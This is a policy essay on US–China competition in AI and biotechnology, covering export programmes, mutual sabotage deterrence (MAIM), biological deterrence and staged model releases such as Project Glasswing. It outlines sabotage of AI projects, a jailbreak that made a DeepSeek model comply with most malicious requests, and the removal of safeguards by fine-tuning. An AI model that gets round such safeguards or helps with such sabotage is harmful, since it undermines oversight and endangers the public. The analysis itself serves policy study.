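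The US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB) wants the country to "outrun" China and also to slow it down, the National Law Review reported. Most of the plan is about outrunning China. NSCEB's *Charting the Future of Biotechnology* (2025) calls for a National Biotechnology Coordination Office to direct the effort across government, and other chapters cover bringing products to scale, military uses, training workers and cooperating with allies. The Federation of American Scientists' *Position on National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology Final Report* (2025) supports the plan's 49 recommendations. The New American's *Congressional panel charts path to biosecurity state*, which is hostile to the plan, puts the minimum cost at $15 billion over five years. That is $3 billion a year, about a ninth of federal biodefence spending, broadly defined, in 2023.

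A country that falls behind in biotechnology seems less likely to stay behind than one that falls behind in AI. It can often license, buy or copy a drug, and gene editing does not design its own successor the way Amodei expects AI to. The more plausible danger is that a country comes to depend on one foreign power for medicines, which would expose it more to coercion than to attack. Slowing China down also looks difficult if Endy is right that biological tools have already spread too far for governments to control.

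A country can lose its lead through its own policies. BioCentury's *U.S. risks ceding biotech to China, commission warns* (2025) points out that the commission finished its report before the Trump administration froze billions of dollars in research funding to elite universities and pushed out a quarter of the staff of the Food and Drug Administration, which approves new medicines. Restricting what China can buy or learn would not restore that funding or replace those staff.

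### Invention or adoption

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks governments misunderstand the race. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, he argues that adopting new technologies matters more than the usual theory suggests. That theory is that a country becomes a great power by inventing technologies first and dominating a few leading industries. Ding focuses on general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which have uses in nearly every part of an economy. In his view, the country that spreads such a technology through its whole economy fastest gains the most, and its institutions largely determine whether it can.

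He bases the theory on case studies of past industrial revolutions and on statistical analysis. For example, according to a *New Yorker* review that his publisher quotes, steel, electricity, chemicals and cars made America the world's leading economy, even though American firms pioneered fewer than a third of the relevant innovations.

Ding's theory makes China look less threatening in one respect. According to ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, he finds that China is much worse than most accounts suggest at spreading technology through its economy, and he told The Wire China that the United States is better at this. On this view, an American government worried about its power should pay at least as much attention to whether factories, hospitals and local governments can use AI as to which country has the best model.

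Anthropic partly agrees. It ranks model quality as the most important part of the competition, but concedes that China could make up for slightly weaker models by putting them to work faster in its economy and security services, and by selling them cheaply abroad. China's "AI Plus" programme aims to get AI into manufacturing, health care, education and government.

The two theories differ most in timescale. Ding explains how economies overtake one another over decades, whereas Amodei fears a military surprise within a few years. Ding's history also covers technologies such as electricity, which could not design better versions of themselves. If AI can greatly speed up its own development, that history is a poor guide to it. If it can't, a few months' lead in models is a small part of national power. In either case, chip controls can still matter under Ding's theory, because running AI across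 a whole economy takes a great deal of computing, so a shortage of chips slows adoption as well as invention.

### Dominance through exports

The Trump administration also wants other countries to adopt American AI. The White House's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, an executive order of 23 July 2025, created a programme to sell complete AI packages abroad. Each package must include chips and data-centre services, systems for preparing data, AI models, security measures, and applications for uses such as farming or health care. Groups of companies choose the target countries and explain who will build, own and run the data centres. The government can support the chosen packages with loans, guarantees, equity investments and insurance against political risk.

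The order's stated purpose is "continued technological dominance" and less dependence on adversaries' technology, even though it looks like wide sharing. Suppliers of the products it covers often keep some control after the sale. A country that builds its hospital records on an American package will probably want American chips, repairs and models for years afterwards, and will find it expensive to change supplier. Publishing open weights ties users less closely to the supplier.

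The programme has moved slowly for an effort to stay ahead of rivals. The Department of Commerce launched it in October 2025, according to Steptoe's *Department of Commerce launches American AI Exports Program*. The department then invited companies to apply between 1 April and 30 June 2026 (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals*, 2026).

Amodei is wary of treating AI as an ordinary trade issue, where the aim is to spread "our technology stack" around the world. In his January essay he compared selling China the means to build powerful AI with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing had made the missile casings. Anthropic still supports the export programme, which is consistent with his view if the chips go to trusted countries and stay there. The White House order requires exporters to follow American export controls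 and rules about end users. Amodei's coalition would also require members to limit how their own governments use AI against citizens.

### Is a lead of months enough?

Amodei's comparison with medieval swordsmen assumes a three-year gap. In its May 2026 paper, Anthropic put the actual lead at several months at least, and it hopes for a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. The most dramatic version of the argument therefore assumes a larger lead than either country has. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how a marginal advantage in models would turn into military domination. Armies also need factories, energy, minerals, logistics and allies, so a country whose model can design a better drone in an afternoon must still be able to build 100,000 of them.

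Defenders of the strategy reply that some advantages don't depend on manufacturing. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese lab had developed Mythos Preview first, the Chinese government could have used it to break further into critical American infrastructure. It expects governments to deploy new abilities of this kind within weeks. There is some evidence that a short head start matters in software. With access to Mythos Preview, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in the whole of 2025. An attacker with the same head start could have exploited some of those bugs before anyone fixed them, though that would fall far short of conquering a country.

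They also reply that a month's lead will matter more as progress speeds up. If a rival always stays six months behind and some measure of ability doubles every six months, the leader is always twice as capable. If AI begins to help with research and the doubling time falls to two months, the same six-month lead makes the leader eight times as capable. To move permanently out of reach, the leader must also improve faster than the rival can copy, steal or rediscover its advances. Amodei's claim about permanence depends on that condition, which nobody has shown to hold.

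The reply also implies that the more decisive a lead would be, the more reason China has to fear an American one. Anthropic expects an overwhelming American advantage to deter aggression and give Beijing a reason to cooperate. But Jervis's theory suggests that a state that expects to become permanently inferior may decide it is safer to act early.

### Would the leader slow down?

Supporters of dominance also say that a lead gives a state time to be cautious. If the United States and China are level at every stage, Amodei told ChinaTalk, it will be rational for both to keep advancing the technology, and basically nothing will stop them. His January essay describes a lead as a buffer that lets democracies build AI more carefully. Anthropic adds that Chinese developers are less careful at present. In 2025 only three of the 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety test results. When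 a US government centre used a common method of bypassing safeguards, one DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models tested.

These figures help explain why Anthropic would prefer an American leader to a Chinese one, but they don't show that an American leader would slow down. Several American companies compete for the same customers, so one that spends six extra months on tests may lose business to another even if China is years behind. Amodei argues that democracies can restrain that competition with common standards and regulation, but that they can do so safely only if an authoritarian rival isn't about to overtake them.

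In September 2026 Amodei asked for some of that restraint, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. He proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, and finally coordination with other governments, including China's. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reported that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed that the industry needed to slow down. Some leading developers therefore wanted to use part of the United States' lead for caution. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, quotes President Trump as saying that "whoever wins AI wins" and reports that he opposed slowing down because the country could not risk losing that lead.

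Slowing down also reduces a country's lead. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, if developers used it well, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. But if the United States slows down enough to lose a year while China keeps its pace, a 24-month lead shrinks to 12 months and a 12-month lead disappears. If the lead is only several months, China moves ahead, which Amodei says a slowdown must not allow. He therefore wants tighter chip limits alongside the slowdown. Those limits would have to lengthen the lead considerably before the United States could give up a year of it.

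Defenders can fairly say that a lead makes caution possible without guaranteeing it, and that a country level with its rival can't slow down alone without falling behind. But two level countries could agree to slow down together. Anthropic thinks such talks will go best when the United States has a large advantage, but it offers little evidence for this. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that China's *Global Times* called Amodei's proposal an attempt to curb Chinese AI through technological barriers. A government that sees the proposal that way will probably be reluctant to accept limits while it is behind, since they could keep it behind permanently.

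## The case for deterrence

Supporters of deterrence doubt that any state can safely keep a decisive capability to itself. They want to stop rivals from completing or using one by changing what those rivals expect to happen if they try. A country that expects to stay behind can threaten to wreck the leader's project.

### Punishment and denial

Deterrence by punishment threatens to leave an attacker worse off even if the attack succeeds, for instance through sanctions or a counter-attack. Deterrence by denial makes the attack likely to fail. Suppose an attack has probability *p* of succeeding, which would gain the attacker *G*, and the victim has probability *q* of inflicting a loss *C* in response. The attacker's expected gain is *pG* − *qC*, and a calculating attacker will not attack if that is negative. Punishment raises *q* or *C*, while denial lowers *p*.

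Suppose an attack has a 60 per cent chance of success, success is worth 100 to the attacker, and the attacker would lose 200 if the victim retaliated. If the chance of retaliation is 50 per cent, the attacker expects to lose 40. If the victim is unlikely to learn who attacked, and the chance of retaliation is therefore only 10 per cent, the attacker expects to gain 40. The victim could still deter the attack by cutting its chance of success below 20 per cent.

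Deterrence by punishment works only if the victim can identify the attacker, has the means and the will to retaliate, and can reach something the attacker values. The attacker must also know about the threat in advance. Deterrence by denial works even if the defender does not know who or where the attacker is, but the attacker must believe that the defences work.

### Mutual sabotage of AI projects

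In March 2025, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) set out the fullest version of this strategy for AI. The paper, which Toner criticised for its approach to terrorism, calls the strategy Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

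Like Amodei, they think superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, could undermine nuclear deterrence, but they draw nearly the opposite conclusion about racing to build it first. If the United States built such a system, China's survival would depend on American goodwill as long as the United States controlled it, and China would be in danger along with everyone else if the United States lost control. China therefore has reason to stop the project whether or not it expects the project to succeed, and the United States has the same reason to stop a Chinese one.

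A rival would first have to detect the project, mainly by spying. It could then threaten or carry out increasingly serious attacks:

| Step | What a rival might do |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Read developers' messages and break into their phones |
| Covert sabotage | Steal model weights, quietly spoil a training run, or make chips fail more often |
| Open sabotage | Delete code, or use cyberattacks to disable a data centre or its power plant |
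| Physical attack | Strike the data centre or power plant |
| Wider hostilities | Strike many data centres, or threaten things unrelated to AI |

A government seeking sole superiority in AI could not easily protect its project. Burying a giant data centre might take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and raise the cost to several hundred billion dollars, and the site would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff. Each government should therefore expect any such attempt to fail before it is finished, and so hold back. Hendrycks and colleagues think the major powers are already in this position, whether or not they realise it.

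They still want governments to make the standoff safer. Rivals should tell each other which acts would provoke which response, so that nobody mistakes sabotage for the start of a war. Rivals should also build large data centres away from cities and agree not to fortify them, much as the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited missile defences to keep both superpowers vulnerable. Inspectors, perhaps assisted by AI, could distinguish a dangerous project from a data centre that runs a shopping assistant. The standoff is meant to last only until states can reach an agreement they can verify.

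Threats to data centres would not deter terrorists who have none. The paper therefore pairs deterrence between states with non-proliferation towards "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. It proposes the controls that Toner criticised, including chips that switch themselves off if smuggled. Deterrence between states also depends on these controls, because a reckless regime with a large store of chips might not respond to threats. Toner's objection that a given level of capability keeps getting cheaper therefore applies to this strategy too.

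### Would the threat work?

Deterrence usually needs a red line, an act that everyone knows will bring a response. Wildeford points out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a nuclear attack is an obvious one. For AI, Hendrycks and his co-authors propose fully autonomous AI research, in which machines design the next generation of machines. They imagine 10,000 copies of a system, each doing research at 100 times human speed. Even if this only sped up progress tenfold, it would fit a decade of AI development into a year.

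An outsider might struggle to tell when a developer had crossed that line. *Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that ordinary progress leads there gradually. A model that writes better software is usually better at AI research too, and each new model can take over slightly more of the work without giving a rival a clear moment to object. Inspections would help, but MAIM relies on the threat of sabotage to obtain them. If that threat is credible only when a rival can see the red line, and the rival needs inspections to see it, then the threat and the inspections each depend on the other already being in place.

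The signs of AI progress that spies can count most easily, such as chips, may also mislead them. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives the example of China stockpiling chips for a nationwide cloud service. Washington might mistake this for a rush to build superintelligence and respond with sabotage. Spies might also miss a new algorithm that needs few chips. DeepSeek's success in January 2025 surprised senior American officials, although they had been watching Chinese AI for years. By August 2025, at least a dozen American companies were developing leading models, some at several sites, so a foreign intelligence service had many places to watch. The information it needs to judge a rival's progress is also largely what it would steal to catch up.

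Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that a red line need not be precise. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never specified the threshold, yet nobody has tested it by taking down the American power grid. Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that governments could clarify the line through continuing talks, and that there would be time to act because most projections have autonomous research taking months or years to produce superintelligence. This is a reasonable defence of vague threats, but it doesn't solve the problem of detection. Everyone would notice a grid failure, but a training run looks much the same from outside whatever it is producing.

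The critics also doubt that sabotage would stop a determined government. Developers save copies of a model during training, so after an attack they can usually resume from the last undamaged copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games that MIRI describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both countries without stopping either. There were only a few of these games, and their results depend on the players' assumptions.

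Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, have a more basic objection. A government that obeys the threat gives up its project, and sabotage can at worst destroy that same project if the government continues. If sabotage succeeds 80 per cent of the time, continuing still leaves a 20 per cent chance of an enormous prize, while giving up leaves none. The threat deters only if the attempt itself does the government further harm, through wasted money, damage to other assets or the risk of war.

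Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the builder would have to spend heavily on protection, leaving less for research, and that by persisting through each warning it would reveal its intentions and justify stronger measures. They add that MAIM can be useful even if it only slows a rival or pushes it towards less risky methods. That is plausible, but the stronger measures include attacks on things other than the AI project, so a strategy that began as denial ends up relying on punishment, which increases the danger of war.

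It is hard to say whether the danger of escalation counts for or against deterrence. A government that fears an attack on its project may attack its rival's first, and its rival can reason the same way. Hendrycks and Khoja say this fear comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist even if nobody had proposed MAIM. They are probably right that rivals would consider sabotage anyway. Agreed warnings would make sabotage less confusing, but if governments also came to see it as normal self-defence, they might resort to it more often on poor evidence.

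### More holders, steadier deterrence?

MAIM mainly concerns two countries. People have long asked whether nuclear deterrence would become steadier or more dangerous with ten countries, and the American political scientists Kenneth Waltz and Scott Sagan gave the best-known answers.

Waltz argued in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981) that more nuclear states might be better if the weapons spread slowly. Leaders often start conventional wars because they expect to win with few losses, but they can't be confident of that against a nuclear state. Even a small arsenal deters an attacker who can't be sure of destroying all of it. Sagan replied that organisations, rather than perfectly sensible leaders, look after the weapons. Officers may want to attack a rival before its arsenal is ready. They may also store weapons where an enemy can destroy them, or follow routines that lead to an accident.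 Waltz and Sagan set out their dispute in a joint book in 1995.

The risk of an accident grows with the number of holders. If each holder had a 1 per cent chance of a serious accident every year, two holders would have about a 33 per cent chance of at least one in 20 years, and ten holders about 87 per cent. These figures are only illustrative, and Waltz could answer that they leave out the wars that deterrence prevents. But they do show how much harm deterrence would have to prevent to offset the accidents.

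Waltz's strongest premise, that leaders know what a weapon such as a hydrogen bomb would do to a city, does not hold for AI. Developers often can't predict what their own next model will be able to do, so a government can easily misjudge both its rival's strength and its own. His premise that forces can survive a first strike holds better, because a country that loses its best data centre can still use spies, hackers and missiles to sabotage the attacker's, at least until better AI lets one side block such attacks.

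Sagan's premises hold more fully. He treated a preventive attack on an unfinished arsenal as one way deterrence fails, whereas MAIM depends on the threat of that kind of attack. An AI accident could also harm every country if a developer lost control of a very capable system. Having more holders of such systems therefore looks dangerous, though having more users of an ordinary model may not be.

A stock of germs is easy to hide, so it could survive an attack, as Waltz's argument requires. But a secret stock deters nobody, and a state that announced one would be admitting to a banned weapon. Sagan's concern about accidents applies especially to germs. In 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer in Britain, died of smallpox after the virus apparently reached her through an air duct from a laboratory on the floor below. The Hoover Institution report compares such leaks with a 1966 accident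 in which the US military dropped four hydrogen bombs on and around Spain. Built-in safeguards prevented a nuclear explosion, and searchers eventually recovered the last bomb from the sea. An escaped virus has no such safeguard and can spread.

### Why threats are weak against biological attack

*Deterrence in the Age of Weaponizable Biotechnology* calls engineered biological weapons nearly impossible to deter, because they can vary so much and because victims may be unable to detect them or trace them to a culprit. Governments still disagree about whether Covid-19 came from a laboratory or a market, and neither explanation involves a concealed attack. A government could also pass a weapon to a proxy group, or make up an attack to justify sanctions or war. Better ways of tracing a pathogen would make punishment more credible, and *Disincentivizing Bioweapons*, a collection of policy papers,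 includes a chapter on attribution as a deterrent.

Identifying the attacker may not be enough to deter a biological attack. The Hoover Institution report says that Russia, North Korea and Syria have used banned chemical weapons in recent years without significant lasting consequences. It warns that states could conclude they would face equally little punishment for using biological weapons.

Germs can infect both sides, which gives an attacker a reason to hesitate. But this also makes a threat to retaliate with germs less believable, because the victim might infect its own people a second time. Endy listed this risk among President Nixon's three reasons for ending the American offensive programme, in an interview with CTC Sentinel, a journal published at West Point. The other two were that the United States already had plenty of weapons and that, as the richest country, it preferred weapons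 others couldn't afford.

That restraint could weaken if a state vaccinated its own population first, or designed an agent that harms some people more than others, which a 2017 Chinese military textbook suggested might be possible. Endy had expected such targeting to rely on genetics. Covid-19 convinced him that an attacker could instead choose a country whose public health system worked badly, and he thought the United States was showing the world that it was vulnerable.

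Small groups are even harder to threaten, since they have no cities or industries to lose and the apocalyptic ones may not fear retaliation. A government may be able to punish a state that sheltered or supplied them, if it can identify one. Otherwise it can threaten arrest, which will deter some people but not those who expect to die.

### Stupidly assured destruction

States might nevertheless try to build a biological version of MAD. In the CTC Sentinel interview, Endy described how a country without nuclear weapons, facing one that has them, could decide to become a "bio power". It would need no centrifuges, and other states would struggle to detect or stop the programme. The price of making DNA to order had fallen from $4 a letter in 2003 to as little as one cent, so the genetic material for a virus with 30,000 letters had gone from about $120,000 to $300. A working weapon would require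 much more, including skilled people and a way to spread the agent, but a state could still be able to afford one.

Such a country wouldn't need to aim carefully, because it would be threatening to destroy everyone if a nuclear power tried to destroy it, an arrangement known as a "dead hand". To make the threat known without openly breaking the ban on biological weapons, it might show that it could make pathogens on demand, and perhaps stage a laboratory accident.

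Endy and his Hoover colleagues call the result of a return to biological weapons "stupidly assured destruction". In their view, mutually assured destruction imposed stability between nuclear powers, whereas states that took up biological weapons again would be acting out of failure and insecurity. These states would encourage others to build such weapons and would weaken the norm that has helped to restrain everyone. Research alone would add to the danger, because laboratories have accidents.

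One objection is that a frightened government might not think the policy stupid. Endy's own account explains why a weak state might want a cheap way to deter a nuclear one, and it would still want one after being told that the world would be worse off. The argument is stronger as a reason to prevent any state from starting. After the anthrax letters of 2001, American spending on civilian biodefence rose to about $10 billion a year and paid for some partly secret high-security laboratories. Endy said a trusting observer would have seen a country preparing for an outbreak, but a suspicious one might have seen it preparing to make weapons. Several governments could rearm this way because each was convinced that another had already begun.

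### Making an attack pointless

The Hoover report therefore favours deterrence by denial. If a country can detect a new disease early, treat it quickly and keep it from spreading, a hostile state has little to gain from releasing one. The idea dates back to at least August 2019, when Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, helped convene experts to discuss making biological weapons obsolete. Strong defences also help when deterrence fails. An apocalyptic group may attack anyway, but it will kill fewer people if the defences work.

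Cleaning indoor air is unglamorous but among the most useful measures. The Hoover Institution report proposes taking it as seriously as Jersey City took clean water when it began continuous chlorination in 1908. The methods would be ventilation, filters and perhaps a form of ultraviolet light that kills germs without harming people. Air filters work against many agents, including unidentified ones, whereas an attacker can get round a vaccine by choosing a different disease. The designers of the full programme estimate that it would cost up to $40 billion a year, compared with about $95 billion a year for the American nuclear arsenal over the next decade.

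Denial works less well against someone who mainly wants to frighten people. The anthrax letters caused only dozens of casualties but had far larger effects on the country. Good treatment would limit deaths from such an attack but might not prevent panic. The defences must also exist before an attacker will take them seriously, and much of the Hoover programme has not been built yet.

In software, denial means fixing flaws before an intruder finds them and keeping backups so that victims have less reason to pay a ransom. Browsers such as Chrome receive frequent updates and are fairly resilient. Power and water companies, however, may leave known flaws unpatched for years, sometimes because they can't shut a system down or because the firm that wrote the program no longer exists. Frequent browser updates won't deter an attacker who knows these systems are vulnerable.

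Denial gives a country a reason to share its defences, since a neighbour that can contain an outbreak protects everyone else and makes the disease less attractive as a weapon. Hendrycks and colleagues apply similar reasoning to technology in general, proposing that states spread a dual-use technology widely if it favours defence and limit it if it favours attack and could do catastrophic harm. They leave open how to treat technologies that favour attack but can do only local harm. Their rule clearly supports sharing vaccines, air filters and software patches, and limiting instructions for making a pandemic virus. Neither this rule nor Buterin's preference for defensive technology clearly settles whether to share AI models that find software flaws.

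## The case for controlled access

Advocates of controlled access think a developer can act before it knows whether its model will mostly help attackers or defenders. It can give the model to a hundred vetted users, see what they do with it, and let more people in later. If it publishes the weights, it can't restrict access afterwards, because open-weight models have "no undo button", as Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel put it in *Beyond the Binary* (2025).

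### What waiting is worth

This argument can hold even if a capability is probably safe. Suppose publishing a model has an 80 per cent chance of bringing benefits worth 100 and a 20 per cent chance of causing damage worth 300. Publishing today is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300, or 20 on average, so a developer that had to choose today would publish. But suppose that waiting a year would reduce the benefits to 90 and let the developer learn whether the model is safe enough. The developer would then publish only if it was, so waiting would be worth 0.8 × 90, or 72 on average.

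In general, if the chance of harm is *p*, the damage is *D* and the loss from delay is *c*, waiting is better when (1 − *p*)*c* is less than *pD*. In this example, waiting would still be better even if the delay eliminated almost three-quarters of the benefits.

That gain comes entirely from what the developer learns during the year. If it learns nothing and publishes anyway, waiting is worth only 12, less than publishing at once. Learning may also be hard. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, quotes the computer scientist David Krueger, who told the Canadian House of Commons that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. A developer that insists on proof of safety could therefore wait forever. Delay can also help if possible victims use it to protect themselves, as in Toner's adaptation buffer.

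Waiting can also cause irreversible losses. If a criminal gang steals a hospital's records through a flaw that a withheld tool would have found, giving the hospital the tool a year later doesn't undo the theft. A patient may die before a treatment arrives. A company that withholds its model may lose users to a foreign competitor and never win them back. And the company can no longer keep the capability out of circulation once somebody else publishes an equivalent.

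Both choices cause permanent losses, and the case for waiting depends on how large those losses are. A six-month delay usually loses about six months of benefits, while a published model that helped someone start a pandemic could do harm that far outweighs the benefits of publishing early. This argument has almost no force for a model that can only tidy spreadsheets, but it also applies to some physical goods. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026), in *The Next Mythos Moments*, warn that the United States may regret selling advanced chips abroad if its own army and intelligence services later run short of computing power.

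### Ways to ration a model

Most controls on AI depend on hosted access. A provider that checks who its users are can apply different rules to different people. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, for example, lets security professionals use its models without some of the safeguards that block help with hacking. The identity check is the weak point. Distillation already relies on fraudulent accounts, and a criminal who passed as a security researcher would get a model with fewer safeguards.

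A developer can also release a model in stages, first to its own staff, then to outside testers, then to customers, and perhaps eventually as open weights. Özcan and colleagues want each step to depend on credible evidence that the developer can manage the risks. The last step is the hardest to justify this way, because people who have the weights can remove the safeguards, even by accident. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning people weakened a model's safety training while adapting it. A defender-first window is a staged release that starts with people who can repair what the model might help others attack.

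Developers should use tests before release to decide which stage is appropriate. Many large developers have published policies that commit them to extra safeguards if a model passes a certain level of ability, but they still have to decide how to act on a test result. Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it found that the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below its best closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge and troubleshooting, according to Zhang. OpenAI concluded that publication could add new biological risks, and went ahead. Other open models scored about as well, which makes the decision easier to defend, because withholding this one would have denied an attacker little.

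Some American officials want the government to make such decisions. Kevin Hassett, who directs the White House National Economic Council, suggested that developers should have to prove a model safe before release, as drug companies do. That standard would be very difficult to meet, for the reason Krueger gives. Drug trials also examine a few intended uses, while people use a general AI model for almost anything. Leicht and Phillips-Robins fear that strict licensing would stifle the American industry, and they propose starting with voluntary reviews at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main centre of AI expertise. They think the centre should develop separate tests for open-weight models, on the assumption that attackers will remove the safeguards. Neither mandatory nor voluntary reviews would catch harm from a model that a company uses internally and never releases.

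### Project Glasswing

The largest trial of a defender-first window began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but declined to release it to the public. The company's stated reason was that abilities like the model's would soon spread, possibly to people not committed to using them safely, and that the software industry needed time to prepare (quoted in Willison, 2026).

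Anthropic gave the model to eleven other launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 further organisations that build or maintain critical software. After about a month, most had each found hundreds of serious flaws in their own software, and together they had found more than 10,000, according to Anthropic's progress report *Project Glasswing* (2026). The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. One partner bank used the model to help stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer.

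Anthropic also searched more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. One of the flaws it found was in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use. An attacker could have used the flaw to forge a certificate and run a fake banking website that looked genuine. The maintainers have fixed it.

Most of the other flaws Anthropic found this way have no known fix. A public dashboard that Anthropic (2026) keeps for open-source software gave these figures on 2 November:

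| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude models found | 37,966 |
| Possible flaws that outside security firms reviewed | 6,376 |
| Reviewed flaws that the firms confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Flaws that Anthropic reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Reports that maintainers acknowledged | 3,635 |
| Reported flaws that maintainers fixed | 629 |

Maintainers had fixed about one in eight of the flaws reported to them, and each fix protects only the users who install it. More than 3,000 of the reports had gone to maintainers without outside review, so some will turn out to be mistaken.

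Finding the flaws had become much easier than dealing with them. A serious bug took two weeks to fix on average, and many open-source maintainers are volunteers, some of whom asked Anthropic to slow down. Companies that own their code did better. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched Claude Security, a scanning product for businesses, customers fixed more than 2,100 flaws. They used Claude Opus 4.7, which was already on general sale, so the volunteers were not held back by a lack of access to the best model.

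Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, thinks the results are much worse than Anthropic implies. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he counted only 217 fixes in Anthropic's own ledger of individual flaws, although the dashboard lists 629. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reported a similar gap in September, when the dashboard listed 421 fixes and the ledger 202. Some of the difference may come from fixes that maintainers released without announcing them. Anthropic did not respond to questions before Poireault (2026) reported the criticism in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. Even 629 fixes is a small number compared with the number of possible flaws.

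The quality of the reports is also in dispute. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 with published details, he rejected 19 as not being security flaws, confirmed six as minor and had yet to assess nine. Outside firms confirmed a much higher share, 94 per cent of the findings they reviewed, but their figure includes flaws that someone had already reported and flaws that maintainers don't consider worth fixing. Curl is only one project, but across all the findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5 per cent as serious, while the maintainers rated 51.3 per cent as serious.

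VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 officially catalogued flaws it could credit to Anthropic, and took this as a sign that the danger was overstated. It could equally mean that defenders fixed the important flaws in time, or that the details stayed secret. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier complains that outsiders have to take the company's word for much of this. Anthropic has a reason to withhold details of unfixed flaws, since publishing them would help attackers, but the secrecy also makes it hard to check whether restricting access was worthwhile.

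OpenAI has tried a narrower restriction. On 1 September 2026 it classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity on its own risk scale, and said only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber abilities, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. The version for ordinary customers refuses advanced hacking requests. OpenAI plans to loosen these limits for more users through a programme called Daybreak.

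Anthropic had withheld all of Mythos Preview, even for ordinary programming, whereas OpenAI withheld one set of abilities and sold the rest. OpenAI's method preserves more of the benefits, but it relies on filters to distinguish an attacker's request from a defender's when the two may be almost identical. Three months earlier, Anthropic had written that it knew of no developer with safeguards strong and precise enough for this.

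### Controls in biology

A company that makes DNA to order can compare each requested sequence with a database of dangerous pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, a specialist reviews the order and the company asks the customer who they are and what they want the DNA for. The company will probably fill an order from a university laboratory with a safety committee and a published vaccine project, and will probably refuse one from an unknown buyer with a residential address.

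Governments also control exports of pathogens and equipment. The Australia Group, an informal group of more than 40 governments that began meeting in 1985, keeps common lists of items whose export its members should license. These include dangerous microbes and toxins, large fermenters, and some machines that can make long stretches of DNA. China and Russia are not members, and the lists don't stop a buyer from getting the same machine from a domestic supplier.

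AI developers can try to keep a model from gaining a dangerous ability. The Arc Institute, a research centre in California, trained its AI model Evo 2 on DNA from across the tree of life but left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. It then published the weights, sharing the model widely while trying to withhold the dangerous ability. But genetic sequences of many such viruses are in public databases, so a skilled user could train the model further on them.

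Tiered access to data is meant to close that gap. Most biological data would stay public, but a researcher who wanted new measurements of which mutations make a virus spread more easily would have to prove their identity, explain the project and perhaps work on a secure computer that doesn't allow downloads. The same arrangement could apply to design tools. Tiered access would do little about data that is already public, so it has to start with results that haven't been published yet.

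Few of these controls are compulsory.

| Control | Legal position |
|---|---|
| Limited access to hosted AI models | Voluntary, at the developer's discretion |
| Testing AI models before release | Voluntary in the US under an executive order of June 2026; the EU requires evaluation of the most capable models |
| Screening DNA orders | Voluntary for most American suppliers as of 2025; a 2024 US framework tied it to federal research money, but President Trump ordered a revision in May 2025 |
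| Australia Group lists | A voluntary agreement between governments, which members enforce through their own export laws |
| Leaving virus data out of training | Voluntary |
| Tiered access to pathogen data and design tools | Mostly a proposal |

### China's draft list

China may make one form of controlled access compulsory. On 16 October 2026 its commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the list that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. Of the 40, 23 concern AI, five biomedicine and 12 solar power. In *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal counts six bans and 17 licence requirements among the AI items.

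One item covers the core technology of large models, including their weights, source code and training methods. A developer would need a licence to export it if the model meets any one of three conditions:

- Training used at least 10^26 arithmetic operations.
- The model has at least two trillion parameters, which are essentially its weights.
- It ranks in the world's top ten in public evaluations, on measures that include performance, amount of use, safety and training efficiency.

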